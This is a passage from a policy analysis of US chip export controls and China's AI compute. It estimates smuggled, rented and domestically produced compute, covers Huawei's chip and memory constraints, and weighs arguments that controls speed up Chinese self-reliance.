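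Licensed H200 sales had added nothing to China's compute by April 2026, though they could add a lot. The Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China* rates the H200 as almost six times as powerful as the H20 and better than any chip Chinese companies can make. Half a million H200s would provide about as much compute as all the AI chips in ChinaTalk's count of China's legal imports. That count leaves out workstation chips, and Chinese companies have reportedly ordered more than two million of an upcoming Nvidia workstation chip, which is weaker but useful for simpler AI tasks.

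### Which unknown matters most

The table uses ChinaTalk's ranges to compare the main unknowns. Its last column gives the ratio of the rest of the world's compute to China's when one source varies across its range and the others stay at their central estimates.

| Source of Chinese compute | Central estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% range | Resulting ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 | 5.8 to 6.2 |
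| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.35 million | 4.4 to 6.7 |
| Chinese companies' chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million | 5.6 to 7.0 |
| Rented abroad | 1.03 million | 600,000 to 1.8 million | 4.5 to 7.3 |

Renting changes the ratio most, and smuggling changes it almost as much. The difference between them may be larger than the table shows, because analysts can use indictments and market prices to estimate smuggling but have little comparable evidence about renting. The US government could remove much of the uncertainty about renting by requiring cloud companies to report their Chinese customers.

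Over a longer period, the largest unknown is how many good chips China can make for itself. In Rhodium Group's strict scenario, the gap in 2030 is between 5 and 17 times, depending only on Chinese production. That range is much wider than any in the table.

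## Chinese chip production and the attempt to make up for weaker chips

Huawei designs most of China's AI chips, and SMIC now manufactures them. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei accounts for about 80% of the computing power that Chinese chip companies produce, so its output is a fair guide to the country's. To catch up with Nvidia, Huawei would have to make far more chips or get large groups of weak chips to do the work of a few strong ones, and it is trying to do both.

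### What limits output

SMIC has no extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which limits how densely it can pack transistors. Its best process in mass production, N+3, fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, according to Epoch AI, while the TSMC process for Nvidia's new Rubin chips fits 224 million. Epoch AI thinks China probably won't have its own extreme ultraviolet machines until after 2030, and expects SMIC's next process to raise density by only about 20%. TSMC is improving as well, so the twofold difference should last through the decade. SMIC's chips also use more energy for the same work. *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap* (Lee, 2026) reports that a teardown of a Huawei phone processor made on N+3 found denser circuits than before but a significant efficiency gap with foreign rivals.

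Every chip factory loses some of its output to defects. The chance that a die (a single piece of silicon) has no defect falls exponentially as the die gets bigger. Epoch AI gives an example in which 70% of 137-square-millimetre phone dies work. At the same defect density, only 12% of 800-square-millimetre dies, about the size of the largest AI dies, would work. This probably explains why Huawei's newest AI chip, the Ascend 950, is slower on paper than its predecessor, the 910C. The 910C has two dies of about 665 square millimetres, and the 950 has two of about 400. At the defect density in the example, about 18% of the larger dies would work and 35% of the smaller ones. The Council on Foreign Relations sees the drop in speed as a possible sign that TSMC made most of the earlier dies and that SMIC is struggling to replace them.

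SMIC is also slow. According to Tom's Hardware, JP Morgan estimated that an Ascend processor takes about eight months to go from blank wafer to finished package, while TSMC needs about three months for similar chips.

Even so, SMIC could probably make more AI dies than Huawei can use. In 2025 SemiAnalysis forecast that SMIC would be able to process 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. It calculated that SMIC could make tens of millions of Ascend dies a year if it used all its advanced capacity for them. Phone processors also need some of those wafers, but for now the supply of high-bandwidth memory limits Ascend production more.

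CXMT, China's largest memory maker, has only just begun to produce high-bandwidth memory in volume. In 2025, Chinese firms relied on smuggled memory and on about 13 million foreign stacks that they had bought before the December 2024 restrictions. Epoch AI expects that stockpile to run out in 2026, and its estimates suggest that Huawei's production that year still depends on it.

| Chip | Source of memory | Estimated number in 2026 |
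|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory that Chinese factories can make in volume | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign stockpile, and stacks smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese high-bandwidth memory | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled high-bandwidth memory | 80,000 |

Half of these chips have no high-bandwidth memory. The 950PR moves data at half the speed of the 910C, and Huawei intends it for the stage when a model reads a prompt, before it starts to answer. That stage requires a lot of calculation but moves relatively little data to and from memory. The smuggling figures are the weakest part of the estimate, since Epoch AI inferred them from unusual jumps in the revenue of two memory distributors.

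The last step is packaging, in which a factory joins the dies and memory stacks into one device. China is relatively strong here. Its packaging firms have assembled chips for foreign customers for decades, and they can still import many of the tools they need. But Huawei's plans demand a lot from them. Huawei originally planned to double performance in each of the next two chip generations. SMIC's transistors will hardly shrink, so most of the gain would have to come from larger dies or more dies per package. A bigger package has more parts that can fail, and each failure wastes more good silicon. According to *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026), Huawei has since raised its target to a sevenfold gain over two generations, partly by designing the chips for less precise arithmetic.

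Huawei plans to start stacking the processor dies of its AI chips on top of one another in 2030. A two-die stack works only if both dies work. In Epoch AI's example, about half of such stacks would work with phone-sized dies, but only about 1% with the largest AI dies, not counting bonding failures. Nvidia expects to stack much denser dies in 2028.

### Huawei's production beside Nvidia's

Anthropic cites figures that put the total computing power of Huawei's chip output at 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027. These match the high case in the Council on Foreign Relations' December 2025 analysis. That case assumes twice as many Huawei chips as the median case, which puts Huawei at under 3% of Nvidia's total in 2026 and 1% in 2027.

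Epoch AI's newer estimate, from September 2026, is close to the high case. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million chips in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million. Huawei's chips would provide the computing power of 880,000 H100s, just under 4% of Nvidia's 23 million. The share reaches 6% at the extremes of Epoch AI's uncertainty. IFP's range for Huawei, which Feith gave the Senate, works out at only about 155,000 to 400,000 H100-equivalents.

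Forecasts of Huawei's chip production have risen. In September 2025, Huawei reportedly planned to make 600,000 910Cs in 2026 and up to 1.6 million dies in all (RCR Wireless, *Huawei to double output of Ascend AI chips*). Since each 910C uses two dies, this would have yielded at most about a million chips. Huawei now seems likely to make about 50% more than that, but its share of computing power has barely changed because some of the chips are weaker and Nvidia is growing quickly.

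The share would be much smaller without foreign memory. Epoch AI estimates that with only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, Huawei would produce about 1/200 as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 1/100 as much in 2028. In the 2026 estimate, Nvidia has 73 times as much usable memory and gets 2.7 times as much computing power from each gigabyte, which multiply to about 200. By 2028, the memory gap shrinks to 11 times as CXMT expands, but Nvidia's advantage per gigabyte grows to nine times, so the total gap is still about 100 times. Better memory supply will therefore help Huawei less than it seems, because its weak processors become the main limit as the memory shortage eases.

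Epoch AI also considered an optimistic case for 2030, in which China makes 18 times as much high-bandwidth memory as at the end of 2026. Huawei could then produce 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents a year, or 12% to 18% of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce in 2028. If this is right, Chinese production looks unlikely to grow as fast as in Rhodium Group's scenarios, where the compute gap narrows to between three and five times by 2030.

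Huawei conceded at its annual conference in September 2026 that its chips were in short supply, though it brought forward the training version of its next chip by three quarters of a year, according to *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026). *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026) reports that the company also shelved plans to sell its AI chips worldwide because Chinese customers wanted more than it could make.

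### How many weak chips can replace a strong one

Huawei argues that progress will depend less on shrinking transistors and more on how quickly data moves between chips, according to Li (2026), in *Huawei's 18-tier pagoda challenges Nvidia's chip-scaling playbook*. Its first big demonstration of this approach was the CloudMatrix 384 in 2025, which used optical links to join 384 Ascend 910Cs across 16 racks. Nvidia's comparable system used copper wires to join 72 Blackwell chips in a single rack. Huawei's system had 5.3 times as many chips, each with about a third of the performance, so it was about 1.8 times as fast. SemiAnalysis concluded that Huawei was a generation behind in chips but arguably a generation ahead in connecting them.

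This approach has drawbacks, which the table shows for a cluster that replaces 100,000 strong chips with 300,000 weak ones. The table assumes that a weak chip has a third of the computing speed and half the memory of a strong one. The power figures come from two Epoch AI profiles, *Huawei Horinger*, on a data centre in Inner Mongolia, and *Colossus 2*, on one in Tennessee. Dividing each site's power by its estimated number of chips gives about 1.5 kilowatts for a Huawei chip and 2.15 for an Nvidia chip. The last row assumes that each chip, with its links, fails once every five years on average.

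| | 100,000 strong chips | 300,000 weak chips |
|---|---|---|
| Computing speed | 1 | 1 |
| Power | 215 megawatts | 450 megawatts |
| Total memory | 1 | 1.5 |
| Chips the network must connect | 100,000 | 300,000 |
| Average time between failures | 26 minutes | 9 minutes |

The extra memory is useful, especially for serving users, but high-bandwidth memory is also the hardest part for China to make, and China would need 50% more of it to reach the same computing speed.

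Failures matter most in training, when thousands of chips must work in sync. One broken machine can hold up all the others, and the developer may have to restart from the last saved copy of the model. Huawei says it has cut daily training failures by 70%, but it hasn't said how many there were before.

The network gets harder to build as it grows. Any chip in Nvidia's 72-chip rack can exchange data with any other at full speed, as can the 384 chips in a CloudMatrix. Huawei's next system, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, is due in late 2026 and will connect 8,192 chips, with a 15,488-chip version planned for a year later. According to Epoch AI, Huawei cannot offer full speed between all the chips at that scale. The Atlas 950 has 64 chips in a rack, 16 racks in a pod and eight pods in a SuperPoD, and data crossing between pods may be slowed by congestion. The system will work well if software can keep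 the heaviest traffic between neighbouring chips, but Huawei hasn't published the measurements outsiders would need to judge whether it can.

Huawei also can't build many of these systems. Even in the Council on Foreign Relations' high case, it would have enough chips for about 600 SuperPoDs by 2027.

A ratio of three Ascend chips to one Nvidia chip is favourable to Huawei. In *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, Cunningham (2026) calculated that replacing one Nvidia GB300 takes about two Ascends to match its memory, three to five to match it in serving users, and eight to ten to match it in training a frontier model. These are engineering estimates, not measurements. If they are right, matching 100,000 GB300s in training would take 800,000 to a million Ascends, more than half of Huawei's production for 2026.

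### Whether cheap electricity makes up the difference

China can generate the extra electricity that weaker chips need. At 1.5 kilowatts a chip, Huawei's entire 2026 output would use about 2.3 gigawatts. That is about three times the average demand of the city of San Diego, which Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* gives as about 0.8 gigawatts, but it is a small addition to a grid the size of China's.

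A shortage of memory and good processors limits China's AI computing, and more electricity would not give it more chips. Plentiful power only makes it practical to run inefficient ones. Huawei uses about 2.1 kilowatts for each H100-equivalent at Horinger, while Colossus 2 uses about 0.85. A country short of electricity might have to scrap chips that use 2.5 times as much power for the same work, but China can keep them running. This benefit may be shrinking in some uses, since Cunningham estimates that the Ascend 950DT needs about as much energy as a GB300 to produce the same amount of text.

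Electricity would matter more if American developers ran short of it, as Aschenbrenner expected, but so far they have found ways around the problem. The owner of Colossus 2 began clearing land in February 2025 and had 946 megawatts in use by June 2026, partly by installing gas turbines across the state border in Mississippi. Work at Horinger began earlier, in October 2023, but the site had reached only 170 megawatts by August 2026. Electricity could matter more after 2030 if China has its own advanced lithography machines by then and the American grid has not kept up.

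### What the largest Chinese sites contain

Horinger is one of the largest AI data centres in China, and it has about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, the largest in the world by that measure. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, reached this figure by counting the cooling units on and around each building in satellite photographs. They used the amount of heat those units could remove to estimate how much power the machines inside could use, and Huawei's sales over time to judge which chips were probably installed. They estimated that Horinger has about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs, together equivalent to 81,000 H100s. The 90% range is 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents, or 3% to 13% of Colossus 2.

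Colossus 2 alone has more computing power than all the chips Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. Huawei could have built a bigger site by putting more of its chips in one place. But even all 907,000 910Cs it had sold by the end of March 2026 would have provided only about 690,000 H100-equivalents, or 62% of Colossus 2's computing power.

China's Horinger data centre is about the size that the world's largest was in August 2024, according to Epoch AI, so by this measure China's biggest sites are about two years behind. Cottier and Bye found only two other Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed it. Huawei is adding a building for 100,000 Ascend 950s, which should bring Horinger to 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028. Epoch AI expects Colossus 2 to have 1.8 million H100-equivalents in early 2027.

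### Serving users, training models and doing research

The clearest success of Chinese chips has been in running models for users. On 1 December 2026 DeepSeek published the software it uses to run its V4.1 Flash model on Huawei's chips, and said that Ascend 950s were already handling substantial live traffic (TechNode, *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips*, 2026). In a two-hour sample, the typical user waited 277 milliseconds for an answer to begin, and the text then arrived at about 138 tokens (short pieces of words) a second. DeepSeek said its operations had shown that Chinese chips can serve users to the highest standard (Chu, *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code*, 2026).

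Those speeds come from a favourable workload. According to DeepSeek figures in 凤凰网's *DeepSeek开源昇腾推理代码* (2026), a Chinese news report, an average of 97.2% of the input was text that the system had already processed and stored. At full load each chip took in about 930,000 tokens a second, but only about 26,000 of them were new. This traffic is realistic, because long conversations with coding agents repeat most of their text, but it is easier to handle than a stream of fresh questions. DeepSeek was also running Flash, a smaller model than its flagship. The sample doesn't show what share of DeepSeek's users the Ascend chips serve.

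Huawei chips could plausibly handle a large share of DeepSeek's traffic. In a leaked discussion with investors, DeepSeek's founder reportedly said that the company had been promised about 16,000 of them. Cunningham estimates that these could process 11 to 17 trillion tokens a day if most of the work went to the Flash model, and that DeepSeek's paying customers need 3 to 10 trillion. So about 1% of Huawei's output for the year could handle one leading developer's paid traffic. Huawei's 950DT suits this work because serving a model depends heavily on memory speed. If the chip costs about $20,000, as Epoch AI assumes, it offers as much memory speed per dollar as Nvidia's B300.

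Training has gone less smoothly. DeepSeek tried to train an earlier model, R2, on Ascend chips, but could not complete a training run even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia. Epoch AI judges that Huawei's software, CANN, remains years behind Nvidia's CUDA, although Chinese developers could improve CANN quickly if enough of them have to use it.

Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, has since had more success. It says it trained LongCat-2.0, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, on more than 50,000 Chinese chips without ever having to restart from an earlier saved copy. Cunningham found the account technically feasible. Only about 48 billion of the parameters are active for each token, so training on 35 trillion tokens took about 10²⁵ calculations (6 × 48 billion × 35 trillion). 50,000 chips comparable to the older Ascend 910B could do that in about 33 days. Meituan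 has not said who made the chips or how long the training took.

LongCat beat GPT-5.5 on two coding tests but trailed it on several others, in some cases by a wide margin, according to The Decoder. In independent tests, it scored level with American developers' smaller, cheaper models. Meituan has shown that a large training run on Chinese chips is possible, but not that such a run can produce a frontier model.

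The technical weaknesses of Chinese chips matter less for research than for a giant training run, because experiments can run on small clusters and a breakdown spoils only one experiment. Developers can also use different makers' chips for separate experiments. Cambricon, a smaller Chinese designer, shipped an estimated 142,000 chips in 2025. They run on different software from Huawei's, so the two are hard to combine in one training run. Running automated researchers is much like serving users, which Huawei's Ascend chips do well.

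A shortage of chips and the low speed of each one hold back Chinese AI research. Cunningham estimates that 50,000 Huawei Ascend 950DTs could do the final training run for a model like Kimi K3 in about 49 days, with a range from 33 to 146, and that 50,000 Nvidia GB300s could do it in about five. If the final run uses a fifth of the project's computing and the rest takes five to ten times as long on the Ascends as on the GB300s, the whole project would take five to eight months on Huawei's chips and less than a month on Nvidia's.

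## The objection that controls speed up Chinese self-reliance and efficiency

US export controls are partly why Chinese developers are short of chips, but critics expect the policy to backfire. They argue that controls free Chinese chipmakers from American competition at home, lead Beijing to spend more on chips than it otherwise would, and push Chinese developers towards methods that need less compute. Critics usually make these claims together, but any one of them could be true without the others.

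### A home market without Nvidia

Nvidia's Jensen Huang is the best-known advocate of the protected-market claim, and his company would profit from the sales he recommends. In remarks prepared for two House committees on 1 December 2026, he argued that restrictions on American suppliers could give Huawei a protected market in which to expand its scale, technologies and standards. He warned against repeating "the same mistake we made with 5G", according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026).

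Huawei is the world's largest maker of equipment for 5G mobile networks. It grew at home, sold abroad at low prices and won contracts in many countries allied to the United States. The United States then spent years persuading those countries to remove the equipment. Huang argues that the same could happen in AI, as Chinese developers who can't buy Nvidia's chips adapt their software to Huawei's, their orders pay for better chips, and Huawei eventually equips data centres in the rest of the world. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, from August 2026, similarly argues that enough demand lets firms cut costs, pay for research and justify larger factories, and that no single Western market can match China's.

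In *Statement of Jensen Huang*, Huang (2026) told the Senate Banking Committee that the world's AI infrastructure should be built on American technology, and that the United States should always get the most advanced chips first and have access to more of them than any other country. He is not proposing unrestricted trade, but a narrow American lead would satisfy both principles, as it would satisfy the H200 rule. This is consistent with his view of AI. Rhodium Group places him among those who regard recursive self-improvement as another step in the normal course of AI development. If they are right, no short period will settle the contest, and it matters more whose chips the world is buying in ten years.

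The history of 5G supports Huang's argument less than he suggests. The United States had little mobile network equipment to sell to China, because European companies had taken over its big manufacturers years earlier, so it did not lose that market by refusing to sell. Huawei also had access to the world's best chip factories. TSMC made its processors until Washington stopped the trade in 2020, and Huawei's phone sales then fell steeply. So 5G shows what Huawei can do with a large home market and free access to TSMC, and it no longer has that access as it competes in AI, though it still has the home market.

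Protection from competition also helps a company less when it can't fill its existing orders. By September 2026 Huawei had too few chips to supply its Chinese customers, so competition from Nvidia would have taken few sales from it. ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment* forecasts that no Chinese chip will equal the H100, which Nvidia released in 2022, before the last quarter of 2027. According to Feith, Nvidia's best chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's and could be 17 times as powerful by 2027. He credits the controls with a significant part of that lead.

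Even so, a chipmaker with more orders than it can fill can charge higher prices, and its suppliers can build factories knowing that someone will buy the output. Demand for Huawei's chips looks secure. *AI Hardware Split as China Targets 9,800 Exaflops by 2030* (Hart, 2026) reports that DeepSeek plans to install 160,000 Ascend 950DTs at a new data centre in Inner Mongolia. That is half the number Epoch AI expects Huawei to make this year, and ten times the number DeepSeek's founder reportedly said Huawei had promised. The plan may therefore depend on chips that Huawei has yet to make.

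Huawei's managers do have the ambition that Huang attributes to them. Guo Ping, who chairs its supervisory board, told newly hired graduates in September that the company's goal in computing is to become Nvidia. According to *Huawei's Big Bets on Becoming Nvidia* (Zhou, 2026), he also thought that rapid change in AI might weaken the hold of Nvidia's CUDA software. Controls probably bring Huawei closer to its goal by giving it customers who would have preferred Nvidia. The benefit will remain small until SMIC and CXMT can supply far more processors and memory.

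### What Beijing would have spent anyway

Milton Mueller, who directs the Internet Governance Project, makes a broader argument in *Jensen Huang saga hides America's big chip blunder*. He argues that the controls are creating the competitor they were meant to prevent, because they push Chinese firms towards local suppliers. Mueller has a less obvious interest than Huang in chip sales to China. He also complains that the scandal over Huang has stopped people asking whether the controls work.

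Some evidence suggests that Chinese investment sped up after the controls began. The Yole Group, a market research firm quoted by RealClearWire (2025), says China has been accelerating the development of an independent chip industry since the United States started what Yole calls a semiconductor trade war. China has 21% of the world's foundry capacity (factories that make chips to other companies' designs), and Yole expects 30% by 2030. But these figures cover all kinds of chips, and most of China's factories make much simpler chips than those used for AI.

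It is harder to tell how much China would have invested without the controls. Mueller cites Big Fund III, a $47 billion state investment fund that Beijing launched in May 2024, and describes it as the latest step in a longer effort. The first Big Fund, launched in 2014, eight years before the October 2022 controls, had about 139 billion yuan. The second, in 2019, had about 204 billion, and the third has 344 billion. If the funds had kept growing in the same proportion, the third would have had about 300 billion.

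On this crude test, controls might explain about an eighth of the third fund. The true share could be larger, because American sanctions on the Chinese telecommunications companies ZTE and Huawei had already alarmed Beijing before the second fund. Much state support also reaches chipmakers by other routes, such as local governments and cheap loans. The funds show that Beijing wanted its own chip industry before Washington restricted AI chips, but not how urgently it would have pursued one without those restrictions.

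China now plans to spend much more on AI computing as a whole. Hart reports that the industry ministry wants 9,800 exaflops of AI computing capacity by 2030, and that planned investment totals $532 billion over five years. Nvidia's data-centre business took in $107.6 billion in the quarter it reported in November, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). At that rate, Nvidia's data-centre customers would spend China's planned five-year total in about five quarters.

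More money can't quickly buy the things China lacks most, such as extreme ultraviolet lithography machines. Controls on chipmaking tools are meant to keep China from getting them, so they work against any boost to self-reliance that controls on finished chips may cause. The AI Futures Project estimates that China may make significant numbers of its own advanced chips in the early 2030s if American enforcement stays mediocre. Strong enforcement that also covers key equipment and components could delay Chinese chip independence until the late 2030s.

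The objection is therefore strongest against a policy that withholds chips but lets China buy what it needs to make them. US policy has partly fit that description, because no countrywide control yet covers immersion lithography machines.

### The American chips that Beijing limited

Beijing restricted purchases of American chips both times Washington loosened the controls, when it allowed sales of the H20 again in July 2025 and when it approved the H200 that December. If the controls were the main reason for China's self-reliance policy, Beijing should have welcomed these chances to buy.

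Nvidia's reports to investors show the effect. In November 2025 its finance chief, Colette Kress, said that H20 sales were only about $50 million in the quarter because geopolitics and growing competition in China had prevented large orders. By May 2026 the US government had licensed H200 sales to selected Chinese customers, but Nvidia still included nothing from China in its forecast, according to Fox Business' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang warns China has ‘all the chips they need’*.

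Some H200s did reach Chinese customers that summer, but EconoTimes reports that they made up less than 1% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, or less than $1 billion, in the quarter ending on 26 July. Huang had valued China's AI market at $50 billion the year before. In its quarterly filing, Nvidia wrote that Chinese restrictions had left it unable to sell all the H200s its licences covered, and it recorded a $0.4 billion charge related to the chip for the first half of its financial year. US policy also contributed to the low sales, because licensed H200s incur a 25% tariff when they enter the United States for compulsory tests.

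In November, Nvidia again forecast no revenue from data-centre chips in China for the next quarter, but this forecast is weaker evidence about Beijing because Nvidia itself stopped shipping H200s to China that month. It did so despite having government approval, ABC News' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026) reports. Nvidia announced the halt during the 11 days between Huang's resignation and his return.

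Beijing's limits weaken the case for selling chips to keep China dependent, because a government that wanted to remain a customer would not have imposed them. In an interview reported by PC Gamer, Huang said that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen to zero and that giving up the market had "largely backfired". But Washington caused only part of that fall, and lifting the American restrictions would not by itself bring the customers back.

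A critic of the controls can reply that Washington had already taught Beijing not to rely on American suppliers. Any buyer might hesitate after the Trump administration's reversals over the H20. Hart argues that the controls have led Chinese buyers to avoid American chips even when licences exist. The purchase limits don't show whether the controls made Beijing keener on self-reliance in the first place, but they suggest that relaxing the controls now would not undo any such effect.

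Many Chinese companies still prefer Nvidia's chips. Nanos and colleagues point to trade statistics in which China records 75 times as much server trade from Taiwan, by value, as Taiwan records sending to China. China counts goods by country of manufacture and Taiwan counts them by first destination, so the difference consists of servers that reached China through other countries. Many of those servers probably contained AI chips.

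This trade means Huawei's home market is not fully protected from Nvidia. Chinese developers who can smuggle or rent Nvidia chips have less reason to adapt their software to Ascends. Stricter enforcement would remove those options and push more developers to Huawei. Huang's argument therefore applies more strongly to the tightening that began in November 2026 than to the earlier controls, which were easier to evade.

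### What scarcity taught DeepSeek

The efficiency claim became popular in January 2025 because of DeepSeek's R1, a reasoning model nearly as capable as OpenAI's o1. According to Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs*, people argued that if a company could compete with the best American models by using a limited number of chips more productively, then frontier AI did not require huge numbers of advanced chips, and the controls rested on a mistake. The Cipher Brief emphasises that DeepSeek did this without the restricted chips.

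DeepSeek's efficiency gains were real. It built R1 on V3, a general model it had released in December 2024. V3 has 671 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, but uses only about 37 billion of them to process each token. This design, called a mixture of experts, cuts the calculation to about an eighteenth of what using every parameter would require. DeepSeek also did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit instead of 16-bit numbers, which saves memory and lets a chip do more operations per second.

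Another of V3's methods was a response to US export controls. DeepSeek trained the model on H800s, which have deliberately slowed links between chips. A mixture of experts sends a lot of data between chips, so the processors would often have been idle while waiting for it. DeepSeek's engineers scheduled the work so that each chip calculated and exchanged data at the same time, and they set aside 20 of each chip's 132 processing units to manage the traffic. A developer with H100s would have had less reason to do this.

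DeepSeek reported that training V3 took about 2.8 million chip-hours, which would cost $5.6 million at a rental price of $2 an hour. Commentators often took this as the cost of creating the model, but DeepSeek's technical report excluded earlier research and experiments from the figure, and these usually take most of the compute. The AI Futures Project cites a later analysis that put the real cost at about $1.6 billion. That figure covers the servers DeepSeek had accumulated, so the two numbers measure different things, and neither is the full cost of V3.

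DeepSeek still needed large numbers of chips. According to the AI Futures Project, it succeeded because it bought many of them just before the restrictions took effect. The H800s remained legal until October 2023, so V3 is evidence of what a talented team can do with good chips that have slow links, and much weaker evidence of what a developer can do without good chips. The AI Futures Project adds that Western models released at about the same time were probably better value than R1.

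DeepSeek's later work followed the same pattern. V3.2, released in December 2025, uses sparse attention, which picks out the most relevant parts of a long text instead of comparing each token with all the earlier ones. This greatly reduces the computation needed to process long documents. But DeepSeek wrote in the V3.2 paper that the model knew less about the world than the leading closed models because it had received less training compute, and that it planned to fix this by using more. DeepSeek had also failed by then to train R2 on Huawei's chips, so its efficient methods had not ended its dependence on Nvidia either.

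Chinese executives have said much the same in public. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese technology outlet 36Kr in 2024 that the company's problem had never been money but the embargo on advanced chips. Moonshot AI has forecast that its major models would take twice as long without foreign compute, and Huawei has admitted that its chips are scarce. Both statements also contradict Huang's 2026 remark that China has all the chips it needs. These companies might exaggerate the shortage to win government help, but they also have reason to play it down to reassure customers and investors.

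The main reply to the efficiency claim is that efficient methods help whoever has more compute. DeepSeek published its methods, so American developers could adopt them, and once both sides use a method, the compute gap is as wide as before. Techniques for coping with slow links between chips are an exception. They narrow the gap because they mainly help the side with slow links recover some of the performance it lost to the controls.

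A more careful version of the claim is that scarcity makes researchers choose better experiments. If tighter controls widened the compute gap from 7 times to 12 times, Chinese developers would have 42% less compute. In the simple model of research, with λ at 0.5, their software would then improve about 24% more slowly. To make up the loss, they would have to get about 31% more progress from the same research compute, or 71% more if λ were 1. Even then, they would have fewer chips to run the resulting models on.

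Nobody has measured how much a chip shortage improves research, if at all. A team rationing its chips may waste less on careless experiments, but it also tests fewer unusual ideas, and some methods prove useful only in large runs. DeepSeek's record suggests that a team short of chips can learn to use them very well, but it is no evidence that DeepSeek would have discovered less with more chips.

### Why the answer depends on dates

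Controls may still help Chinese chipmakers more than they hurt them in the long run. Whether that would make the controls a mistake depends on when AI takes over most AI research. ICLE's *US Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors* treats timelines as the fundamental question in the dispute. CSIS sees the controls as being about AI, not semiconductors as such, so a stronger Chinese chip industry would count against them only if it developed in time to affect the AI competition.

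Rhodium Group's two scenarios can test the self-reliance objection in its strongest form. The table repeats the estimated ratios of American to Chinese compute.

| US policy | Gap in 2027 | Gap in 2030 if Chinese production is weak | Gap in 2030 if it is strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transactional approach | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Strict enforcement | 12 | 17 | 5 |

The assumption most damaging to the case for controls is that strict controls cause the entire difference between weak and strong Chinese production. Under that assumption, strict enforcement leads to strong production and the transactional approach leads to weak production, but the gap in 2030 is 5 either way. Strict enforcement therefore leaves the United States no worse off in 2030 and gives it a gap of 12 instead of 7 in 2027.

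The assumption is almost certainly too harsh, because Beijing began its chip programmes early and limited purchases of American chips even when it could get them. If American policy had no effect on Chinese production, strict enforcement would give the larger gap in 2030 as well, at 17 against 5 or 5 against 3. The truth probably lies between these cases, so on Rhodium Group's figures the self-reliance objection doesn't defeat the argument for tighter controls before 2030.

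The larger gap created by strict controls in 2027 would matter very little if research continued at its present pace, but a great deal if research sped up sharply that year. In the simple model, with λ at 0.5, φ at zero and the leader tripling its software quality in a year, a follower at a gap of 12 would end the year with software about 9% worse than at a gap of 7. If automation made research ten times as fast on both sides, as Aschenbrenner expected, the follower's software at the larger gap would be little more than a third as good as at the smaller one.

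Controls on chipmaking tools take longer to matter than the others. A developer that loses access to new chips or rented compute feels the effect within a year or two, but a shortage of new tools may take several more years to affect the AI models that a chip factory's customers build. Controls on finished chips, smuggling and renting therefore matter most if the decisive period comes around 2027, while tool controls matter more if it comes in the 2030s.

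Huang's allies also have an argument that the ratios don't account for. In Rhodium Group's transactional scenario, American cloud companies could cut off their Chinese customers if AI research suddenly accelerated. A gap of 7 could then widen overnight, and China would have had less reason to build its own industry in the meantime. This would work only if officials recognised the acceleration when it came and acted despite Chinese threats of retaliation. Beijing would also have to accept depending on American cloud companies, and it has already resisted a similar dependence by limiting purchases of the H20 and H200.

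The case for strict controls would be much weaker if research automation came later. On the harsh assumption, the gap in 2030 is the same on both paths, but strict controls leave China with a stronger chip industry. If takeoff came in 2033, that industry might still be growing, while on the other path China would still depend on suppliers that Washington could cut off. The AI Futures Project, which strongly supports the controls, accepts part of this argument. It expects the crucial period to be 2027 and 2028, but says that if rapid self-improvement doesn't arrive until the 2030s, "China will be in a strong position". It says the same about electricity, where China's advantage would have more time to matter.

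The AI Futures Project does not conclude that the controls would have been a mistake in that case. It thinks strong enforcement delays Chinese chip independence, so it expects tighter controls to turn a lead that nearly vanishes by 2030 into one that lasts to 2035 and beyond. Mueller thinks controls speed up Chinese production, so he sees a later takeoff as making the case for them worse. Both sides agree that time favours China, but they disagree about whether controls raise or lower Chinese output. Production at SMIC and CXMT over the next two or three years would provide early evidence, especially if Washington tightened the controls on tools during that period.

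A Chinese response stronger than Rhodium Group's optimistic case would also change the result. If rapid automation were as likely to come in 2030 as in 2027, the strict policy would lose its advantage in the simple model by provoking China into narrowing the 2030 gap to about 3.5, compared with 5 under the transactional policy. Epoch AI's forecasts of Huawei's output make this look unlikely, since they suggest that even a gap of 5 would require faster growth than China is on course for. But those forecasts assume that China won't have its own extreme ultraviolet lithography machines until after 2030, and they would no longer hold if it got them sooner.

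Exports of Chinese chips would do a different kind of harm. Nvidia executives met the House Foreign Affairs Committee in 2025, and TweakTown's *NVIDIA says Huawei AI GPU demand will skyrocket* cites a senior staff source on the risk. If DeepSeek or another developer optimised a popular open model for Huawei's chips, the source said afterwards, customers around the world might want the chips too. Part of this has now happened, because DeepSeek has published the software that runs its V4.1 Flash model on Huawei's Ascend chips.

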